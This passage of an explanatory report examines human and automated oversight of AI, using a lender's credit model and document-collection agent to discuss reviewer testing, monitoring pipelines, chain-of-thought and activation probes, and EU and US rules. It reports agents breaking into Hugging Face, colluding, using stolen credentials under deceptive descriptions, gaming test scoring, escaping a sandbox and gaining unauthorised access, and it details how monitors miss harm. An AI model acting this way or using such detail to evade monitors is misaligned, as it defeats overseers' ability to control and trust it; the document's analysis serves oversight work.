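Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but warn against giving up on human oversight before it is clear what would make it effective. They point to studies in which people caught machine errors. In one, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the wrong risk scores from a screening tool.

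Green expects better design to help somewhat but doubts that it can solve the problem. Organisations buy algorithms because they outperform staff, then ask the same staff to check the results. He considers this checking harder than making the prediction. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Even a perfect reviewer would not make an unjust use of an algorithm acceptable, and might make that use harder to oppose.

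The last argument is strong where the use itself is the problem, as Green believes it is with police facial recognition. It matters less for credit scoring, where most of the dispute is about errors and unequal treatment. His point about staff checking a superior system also assumes that the staff have nothing to add, but a loan officer can check an income field against a payslip without being better than the model at predicting defaults.

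The two sides are closer than they appear, because Green would allow human oversight that has passed a test. He would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. The experiments support him on this, since in most of them it would have been wrong to assume that a reviewer would catch the errors.

### Aids other than explanations

One alternative is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the output. According to Spillner and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs of this kind reduced overreliance more than simple explanations, although participants liked them less. But in Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who took longer over their first choice were less willing to change it. For the lender, that could mean more wrongful overrides, the error its reviewer most needs to avoid.

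Software can also show her how uncertain the model is. One method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set for an applicant contains only "will repay", the decision goes ahead. If it also contains "will default", an officer decides. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that limiting people to the proposed set improves accuracy in some tasks with many possible answers. With only two possible answers, the method just selects cases for review. The 95% probability holds only while applicants resemble those the provider used to calibrate the method, so drift can invalidate it.

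A fairness alert compares the treatment of similar people. The lender's software could change an applicant's sex or postcode, run the model again, and alert an officer if the score moved by more than a few points. The officer would then have a specific case to review and a reason to review it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) questions whether a fairness monitor succeeds if it detects only one kind of violation. The lender's monitor would never flag the one-line credit model, which uses neither sex nor postcode, even if that model were wrong far more often about women than about men.

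The design of the job matters too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

Participants then sketched screens that would have helped them. The sketches grouped unusual and borderline answers, showed the AI's confidence, and included reminders to take breaks. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade so that reviewers would not feel obliged to check every test. Faas and colleagues recommend giving reviewers varied work and some freedom to choose how they do it.

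The workshops recorded how people felt about the task but did not measure whether the new screens helped them find more errors. Some participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. A lender that lets officers choose their cases should therefore assign part of the sample at random.

### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the reviewer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but a reviewer could satisfy every item and still overturn 10% of correct outputs. The auditor could instead test whether reviewers detect and fix wrong outputs. This gives direct evidence but takes time and expertise, and a result for one task may not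 apply to another.

They suggest using a checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. A simple trial may be enough to test causal power. An officer overrides a test case, and the auditor checks whether the refusal letter stays in the system. Epistemic access is harder to test because the auditor needs cases with known answers.

The lender could put files with planted mistakes, such as misread incomes, into the officers' normal queue and block the resulting letters. To show with 95% confidence that she overturns less than 3.2% of correct outputs, an officer would have to review about 95 correct outputs without overturning any. People may look harder when errors are common, so only one file in 20 should contain a mistake if the test is to resemble normal work. A test with 100 planted mistakes would then need 2,000 files and 200 hours of work, which the lender could divide among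 its officers. The test would measure the share of mistakes they catch as a group to within about ten percentage points.

The same test could compare review with explanations, review without them, and the model alone. Testing the model alone is essential, because a reviewer might do better with explanations and still add more errors than she removes.

Experiments with planted mistakes cannot answer every question. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. An auditor therefore can't count unfair outputs until someone has chosen a definition. Without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement as compliant in hindsight. Small firms may also be unable to afford the experiments.

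It is also unclear how often to repeat a test. An update to the model is one good reason to repeat it, even if the update is an improvement. Suppose an officer reviews 10,000 outputs a month, correcting 60% of the wrong ones and overturning 2.5% of the right ones. If the model's error rate is 5%, her review reduces the month's errors from 500 to about 440. If the provider then cuts the error rate to 3% and she works exactly as before, her review raises errors from 300 to about 360.

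## Automated monitoring of language models and agents

A credit officer can check one output from the credit model in six minutes, but the lender's document-collection agent takes 50 steps per application and may write pages of text between steps. Companies that run such agents check them with automated monitors, software that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and raises alarms. Some of what these monitors read is itself a kind of explanation, so explainability research can contribute more to automated monitoring than to counting errors.

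### More text than people can read

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

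The dataset contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent wrote and did. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, which average about three-quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens each, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for the whole set, or nearly 40 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, containing errors that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents' summaries also tended to repeat the justifications in the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had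 used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading, because Sol agents had taken part in the attack. A lender that uses one language model to monitor another has the same problem. It needs to know how often the monitor catches harmful sessions and how often it flags harmless ones, just as it needs to know how often a credit officer makes mistakes.

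### One session through the pipeline

Suppose the lender's agent needs a payslip, and the employer's payroll website rejects its request. The agent searches the lender's mail archive, which it has permission to read, and finds a message containing a payroll manager's password. Its next step would be to log in as the manager. A monitoring pipeline could handle the session like this:

1. A cheap filter scores every step. The first 30 score low, but the plan to use the password pushes step 31 above the threshold. The software holds the login and passes the session on.
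2. A stronger language model reads the whole session, including the instructions that set out the agent's permissions. It concludes that the login would probably exceed them and sends an alert.
3. A member of staff on duty reads the summary and the lines it refers to. She confirms that nobody gave the agent this login.
4. She ends the session and hands the application to a credit officer. She also warns the employer about the exposed password and searches the logs for other sessions that opened the same message.

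The second stage needs the whole session because each step looks acceptable on its own. The agent may search the archive and, on other days, log in to payroll websites with its own account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the same reason for moving from checks on single actions to a monitor that follows the entire session. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then published the results on the public site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked.

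The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the replayed sessions didn't always go the same way as the originals.

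### Ten true alarms among a thousand false ones

The pipeline needs several stages because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful sessions while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million sessions, it raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. With p as the share of harmful sessions, H as the detection rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is:

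p × H / ( p × H + (1 − p) × F )

Here that is about 1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate F would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm in 100,000 harmless sessions.

A second stage makes this manageable. Suppose the stronger model reads only the flagged sessions, and sends on 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones:

| | All sessions | Flagged by the filter | Sent to a person |
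|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share that are harmful | 0.001% | 1% | 32% |

At half an hour per alert, staff would spend 15 hours on the 29 remaining alerts instead of 505 hours on 1,010. But the chance of catching a harmful session would fall from 99% to 94%. The 2% figure is also too low if both stages make the same mistakes. For example, if both treat any mention of passwords as a sign of a break-in, the second stage will confirm most of the first stage's false alarms.

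The effect of a 0.1% false-positive rate also depends on whether it applies to each session or each step. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, will flag 4.9% of harmless 50-step sessions, or about 49,000 in a million.

With 10,000 sessions a month, the first filter would give the lender about ten false alarms a month and a true one every ten months. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the true one. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which uses software to flag faulty environments for training its Claude models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed these flags, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

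The lender sees only one harmful session every ten months, which is too few to measure a 99% detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of harmful sessions, the lender would have to stage about 300 of them, and the monitor would have to catch every one. Showing at the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless sessions without an alarm, which are easy to collect from ordinary work. The value of the detection test depends on how closely the staged sessions resemble the harm that will actually occur.

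### Four things a monitor can read

A monitor can read a system's inputs and outputs, its actions, its chain of thought, or its activations. The chain of thought is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes each token.

| What the monitor reads | What it could reveal at the lender | Main cost | What it misses |
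|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | A user asking the agent to forge a payslip | Running a classifier on every message | The misused password, because the request and the finished file both look normal |
| Actions | The search of the archive and the attempted login | Waiting for a check before an action can run | The purpose of earlier steps that look harmless |
| Chain of thought | The plan to log in as the manager | Having a language model read long texts | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
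| Activations | A pattern that also occurred in past examples of unauthorised access | Access to the model's internals and labelled examples | Kinds of harm unlike the examples |

Classifiers of inputs and outputs are mainly useful against people who misuse a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, arranged the checks in stages. They reported using one-fortieth of the computation of a classifier run on every exchange, and refusing 0.05% of real traffic. That is 500 refusals per million exchanges, presumably nearly all of harmless requests.

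Monitoring actions suits a lender that buys its agent from a provider, because the lender can log how the agent uses the lender's mail and files. The lender can also have a second model approve risky actions before they run. OpenAI offers this feature, called auto-review, in its programming agent Codex. In its August 2026 incident report, OpenAI says that, based on preliminary experiments on sessions from the Hugging Face attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

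### The chain of thought as explanation and evidence

An agent's chain of thought might contain the sentence "The site rejected my request, so I will use the manager's login." This explains the agent's next action and is also evidence that the agent is about to exceed its permissions. An explanation of a credit score rarely provides this kind of warning, because it describes a calculation that has already finished.

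In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor detect misbehavior. Their model had learned to pass programming tests by cheating. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that could also read its chain of thought caught 95%. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, a later OpenAI study using 13 evaluations also found that reading chains of thought worked substantially better than reading actions alone. The study described current models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

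Chains of thought also help people investigate incidents afterward. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training runs and found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task had become more common during one run. The training had rewarded some of these attempts because they led to correct results. A log of actions could show that an agent had tried an unusual address, but its chain of thought made it much easier to find out why.

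Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on how faithfully the text reflects the model's reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving an expert's supposed answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

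A chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose one answer in ten depends on a hint, and the hint appears in the chain of thought in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. Among answers whose chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%, still depend on one, which is only slightly below the original 10%. If the chain of thought does mention a hint, the answer is certain to depend on it.

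A monitor can work despite this imbalance, because it only needs the text to reveal harmful plans often enough. An applicant who receives a chain of thought as the reason for a refusal needs a more complete account, since an omitted factor may have decided her case. Harmful plans may also appear in the text more often than hints do, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a task with many steps is harder to complete without written reasoning.

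*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a mid-2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including several from OpenAI, called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo. One reason is that if developers reward or penalise a model for what its chain of thought contains, the text may come to reflect the reward more than the reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training but found that configuration errors had introduced it into a fraction of its runs.

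Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company should therefore retest its monitor whenever the underlying model changes. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, wants an industry-wide standard for the monitorability of chains of thought. The lender would benefit from such a standard, since it can't tell from a provider's sales material how much of a model's reasoning a monitor could read.

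Even a faithful chain of thought can contain a false belief. During a security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model correctly reasoned that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that the environment was a simulation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, quotes this account in a letter to the company. A monitor that checked only for malicious intent might have passed the session, while one given the limits of the exercise could have flagged it.

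### Probes on the model's activations

Researchers in interpretability have found that a model's activations often differ in a consistent direction depending on whether a text involves a certain concept, such as deception. A probe uses this difference to classify new text. In the simplest kind, a developer collects examples with and without the concept, records the activations h at one layer of the network, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the following score is high for the first group and low for the second:

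score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose the activations for one token are three numbers, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, with weights of 1, 2 and 1.5 and a constant of −2. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.4 + 2.25 − 2 = 0.65, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.66. The developer averages the token scores over a passage, or takes the highest, and sets a threshold.

In a model with 70 billion parameters, a layer might have about 8,000 activations per token, so a probe on that layer needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, against roughly 70 billion for the model itself. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language-model monitors in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The probes recognised conversations that could lead to serious harm about as well as medium-sized language models did, using about a millionth of the computation. The paper recommends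 probes as a first filter, followed by a monitor that uses more computation.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive answers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses, depending on the test. They still consider this performance insufficient as a robust defence. In a million sessions, ten of them harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so a probe at that threshold would need a good second stage to check the sessions it flags.

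A probe gives the reviewer a score but doesn't explain it. If it scores step 31 at 0.93, she still has to read the session to find out about the password. The probe may also have learned something other than what its developer intended. Examples of unauthorised access usually mention passwords, so a probe trained on them might flag an employee who asks how to change one. A probe's weights are fitted to one version of the model, so the developer has to check or refit them after an update.

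The lender usually can't build a probe, because a provider that sells access to a model over the internet doesn't share the model's activations. The lender may not get the full chain of thought either. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty excerpts of this text. In practice, the provider runs the monitors that rely on interpretability, and the deployer has to trust that they work.

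### What companies say they run

Most of what outsiders know about automated monitors for language models and agents comes from the companies that use them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pipeline that checks the company's internal work. Activation classifiers run on every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

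OpenAI first required this monitoring for training and tests that involve tools. In August it extended the requirement to all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system for customers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when a monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review the action before it continues, while a task that runs through the programming interface stops. The company warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. If the lender's agent used that interface, a false alarm would leave a loan application half finished, so somebody would have to watch for stopped tasks.

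Anthropic says it runs classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its generally released models to block prohibited hacking activity. For its own security tests, it has added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. If the classifier finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company checks most other internal use of its agents afterwards.

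A monitor can't detect harm in traffic it doesn't cover. If a monitor detects 99% of the harmful sessions it sees but runs on only 80% of traffic, it catches about 79% overall, provided that harm is equally common in the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run its bioweapons classifiers on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap the company disclosed in a risk report.

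### Alarms before the Hugging Face breach

Coverage was also a problem in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its monitoring of chains of thought focused on other work. In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. According to METR, about 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

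The company's other monitoring did raise alarms, some of them weeks earlier. Its own report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know the message board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detects an agent scanning the internal network | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that stopping the test is not required |
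| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the software store | Staff find that agents had taken control of the store, shut it down and fix the flaws they know of; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice; Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stops the tests and on 20 July finds the link to Hugging Face |

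Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In one case, on 27 June, a tool detected network scanning and people found its source, but they let the test continue, perhaps because scanning looked normal in a test of hacking skills. A better detector wouldn't have changed that decision, but a rule to pause whenever an agent leaves its assigned area might have.

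OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents stated their plans openly in their chains of thought. But the company built the expanded monitoring system after studying the incident, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different one. METR did not examine how effective the safeguards were, because that was outside its remit. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test.

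Anthropic discovered its incidents even later. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside evaluator's test environment. The earliest case dated from April and went undetected for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It acknowledges that until then it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

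### The pauses that followed

Both companies stopped some of their work while they extended their monitoring. By 25 July, OpenAI had ended all use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI, it held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new requirements were in place.

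Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. The company had to modify the classifier for use in training so that it would not give models an incentive to avoid detection.

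Both companies controlled the models and could do without the work for a while. A two-week halt would be much harder for a lender with no fallback for its agent.

### Stopping an action or reporting it afterwards

A monitor that reports an agent's actions only after they happen leaves time for harm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in that hour, so the company is also working on tools that end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

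Blocking an action until a monitor approves it avoids the problem but slows down harmless sessions too. If a check takes four seconds, checking all 50 steps would add more than three minutes to each application. The lender could limit these checks to actions that are hard to undo, such as logging in to an outside system or sending a letter. Five such actions per application would add 20 seconds, and a slower monitor could read the rest of the session later the same day.

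### Reading users' data

An agent's session contains whatever the agent has read, which at the lender means payslips, bank statements and e-mails from employers. A monitor that covers everything processes all of it. False alarms are therefore a privacy problem as well as a waste of time. Staff would open about 1,000 harmless sessions in every million with the single filter, and only about 20 with the second stage. Staff still have to check a few sessions that the monitors did not flag, because the lender has no other way to find out what the monitors miss.

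Estimating how often problems occur requires less personal data than stopping them. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI removed identifying details from users' conversations with an older model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. This gave estimated rates of unwanted behaviour without linking any of it to a user. OpenAI notes that such estimates are imperfect, partly because what users ask changes over time.

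However, the company has to identify a harmful session, and often its user, to stop it. Some misuse only becomes visible across several conversations, and OpenAI says it has given its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. A security researcher whose legitimate questions put her in that group would have more of her conversations monitored than other users do.

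## Follow-up by providers, auditors and regulators

A lender can use its own files to find a fault in software it bought, but it usually can't repair the software, and it doesn't know who else uses the same version. OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate and pause the agents in the 2026 incidents because they had built the models. The lender has to get its provider to act, and may need an authority to intervene if the provider refuses.

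### From one complaint to 25 lenders

When the applicant with the misread payslip complained in June, an analyst traced her November refusal to form 7, the provider's software that prepares the model's inputs. The lender could now approve her loan and close the case, but form 7 would go on treating other people's half-month pay as a full month's. Correcting the fault for everyone takes more work:

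1. The lender searches its logs since November for half-month payslips. It finds 140, and 60 of these led to a refusal that the right income would have reversed.
2. It sends the provider the case numbers, the software version, the logged inputs and copies of the payslips with the names blacked out.
3. The provider runs form 7 on the payslips and gets the same wrong incomes. An engineer finds that the software reads the amount but ignores the pay period.
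4. The provider looks through its customer list. Of its 40 lenders, 25 use form 7. It tells all 25 to send half-month payslips to an officer until it has a repair.
5. It writes form 8 and tests it on the misread payslips and on several thousand ordinary ones, in case the repair breaks something else.
6. Each lender installs form 8, rescores its old refusals and writes to the people it should have accepted. The provider chases the lenders that haven't confirmed.

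Sixty wrong refusals in seven months is fewer than nine a month, which raises the lender's error rate from 5% to about 5.09%. No test of the overall error rate would detect that increase. But if the other lenders have similar numbers, form 7 has led to 1,500 people being wrongly refused.

The engineer in step 3 needs the payslip, the logged income and a working copy of form 7. The explanation of the applicant's score helps little with the repair.

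The first and last steps are probably the most likely to fail. A lender that treats each complaint as an isolated case never looks for the other 139 payslips. A lender that has deleted its November logs can't find the applicants it refused that month.

### What Article 72 asks of the provider

Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that it has reason to think breaches the rules, and to inform deployers. Article 72 requires the provider to look for such problems by "actively and systematically" collecting, documenting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Waiting for complaints would hardly be enough. The provider might ask every lender for its monthly overrides, with reasons, and for default rates by type of employment.

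Pooling data from several lenders helps the provider monitor small groups. Detecting a rise in errors among the self-employed from 14% to 20% took about 230 labelled cases, and 25 lenders could supply these with ten cases each if their applicants are comparable. But the article only mentions data that "may be provided by deployers", which doesn't clearly entitle the provider to demand them, and lenders may regard default rates as commercial secrets. The provider would therefore be wise to agree access to the data in its contracts.

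The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, logging and human oversight. The provider can do this mostly from records and error counts. It needs explanations when it has to check that its own explanation tool still works, for instance after retraining. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The payslip fault is an example, since the scoring model worked correctly but received the wrong income.

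The monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data of police forces and other law-enforcement deployers. The Act defines these as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A company that sells facial recognition to the police must still monitor its product, but it may receive data on crashes without learning how often the software identified the wrong suspect. There is a good reason for the exception, but it also removes evidence about a use in which errors can get someone detained.

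Each provider must base its monitoring on a written plan included in its technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission need only issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The *Article 72* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both versions. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the change offers more flexibility by no longer prescribing a harmonised plan.

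Flexibility makes sense when the same article governs credit models and lift controls. But two providers of credit models may count errors differently, so an authority can't easily compare them. Guidance that arrives in September also leaves providers only three months before the duties for credit models begin.

Providers pay for this monitoring, and national governments fund the authorities that check the results. For these checks, the Act gives authorities access to the documentation and the training and test data. They can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

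### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within days to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

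The deadlines, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, depend on the harm:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are the latest permitted reporting times. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first.

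Whether form 7 counts as a serious incident depends on the harm that resulted. The law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, an incident or malfunction may include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. But it must also lead to one of the listed harms, and a wrongly refused loan isn't one of them. If most of the misread payslips belonged to women who had returned from maternity leave mid-month, the refusals might amount to sex discrimination, and the provider might have to report them within 15 days. If the fault affected lenders in several countries, it might even count as a widespread infringement, which cuts the deadline to two days.

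The provider can't tell from an error count which of these situations it is in. Someone has to identify the 60 people, which is difficult if the lender blacked out their names.

The reporting period under Article 73 can start with the deployer, because it runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, a lender that understands the problem on 1 June and tells the provider on 12 June has used up 11 of the 15 days.

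After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An engineer who fixes the fault by overwriting form 7 with form 8 before the authorities are informed could therefore break the law. Keeping an archived copy of form 7 should avoid this. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification.

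The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The reporting duty, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, probably won't apply to credit models before December 2027.

### How US supervisors look at banks' models

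Banks have had to think about failing models for much longer. US supervisors issued general guidance on model risk in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Two of its practices match what the lender's head of credit risk has been trying to do. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, such as predicted and actual defaults. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. When performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. It may also use an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. During a recession, for example, the lender could deduct 15 points from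 every score until the provider has retrained the model.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are competent, independent and influential enough to get changes made. An analyst who reports to a manager whose bonus depends on loan volume might be competent but lack independence and influence.

Explanations are optional. A bank can examine a model's theory to assess whether its design is sound, but the agencies note that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They accept that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods. The bank should still understand the vendor's model and monitor its results. It can monitor them by counting defaults.

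The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. For a bank in the lender's position, it would cover the scoring model but not the agent that reads payslips, although the bank's general risk management should still cover the agent. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

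Bank examiners have an advantage over most other supervisors of AI because they can already inspect a bank's books and question its staff. Banks pay for their own validation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) funds its supervision mainly through fees on the banks it oversees.

### Changes approved in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that keep changing after it has allowed them on the market. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a model improves with retraining, its manufacturer may have to either submit repeated applications or let the model become outdated.

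In December 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let companies release planned updates to a device without another application. Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain the model for a new brand of scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if it still finds at least 92% of cases in a fixed test set. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release the update once it passes that test.

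Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment and documented don't count as substantial modifications. A credit provider could plan its January retraining in this way and set a separate limit on errors among self-employed applicants, so that a better average couldn't hide a worse result for them.

A plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, so changes in patients or hospitals have to be detected in other ways, such as through reports of harm. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The deadline is five working days when they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

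*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices, reported to the FDA's database between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% involved actual harm, and 66% were hazards that could have led to harm. Problems with the data going into the device, like the payslip fault, contributed to 82% of events. Only 7% of events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself.

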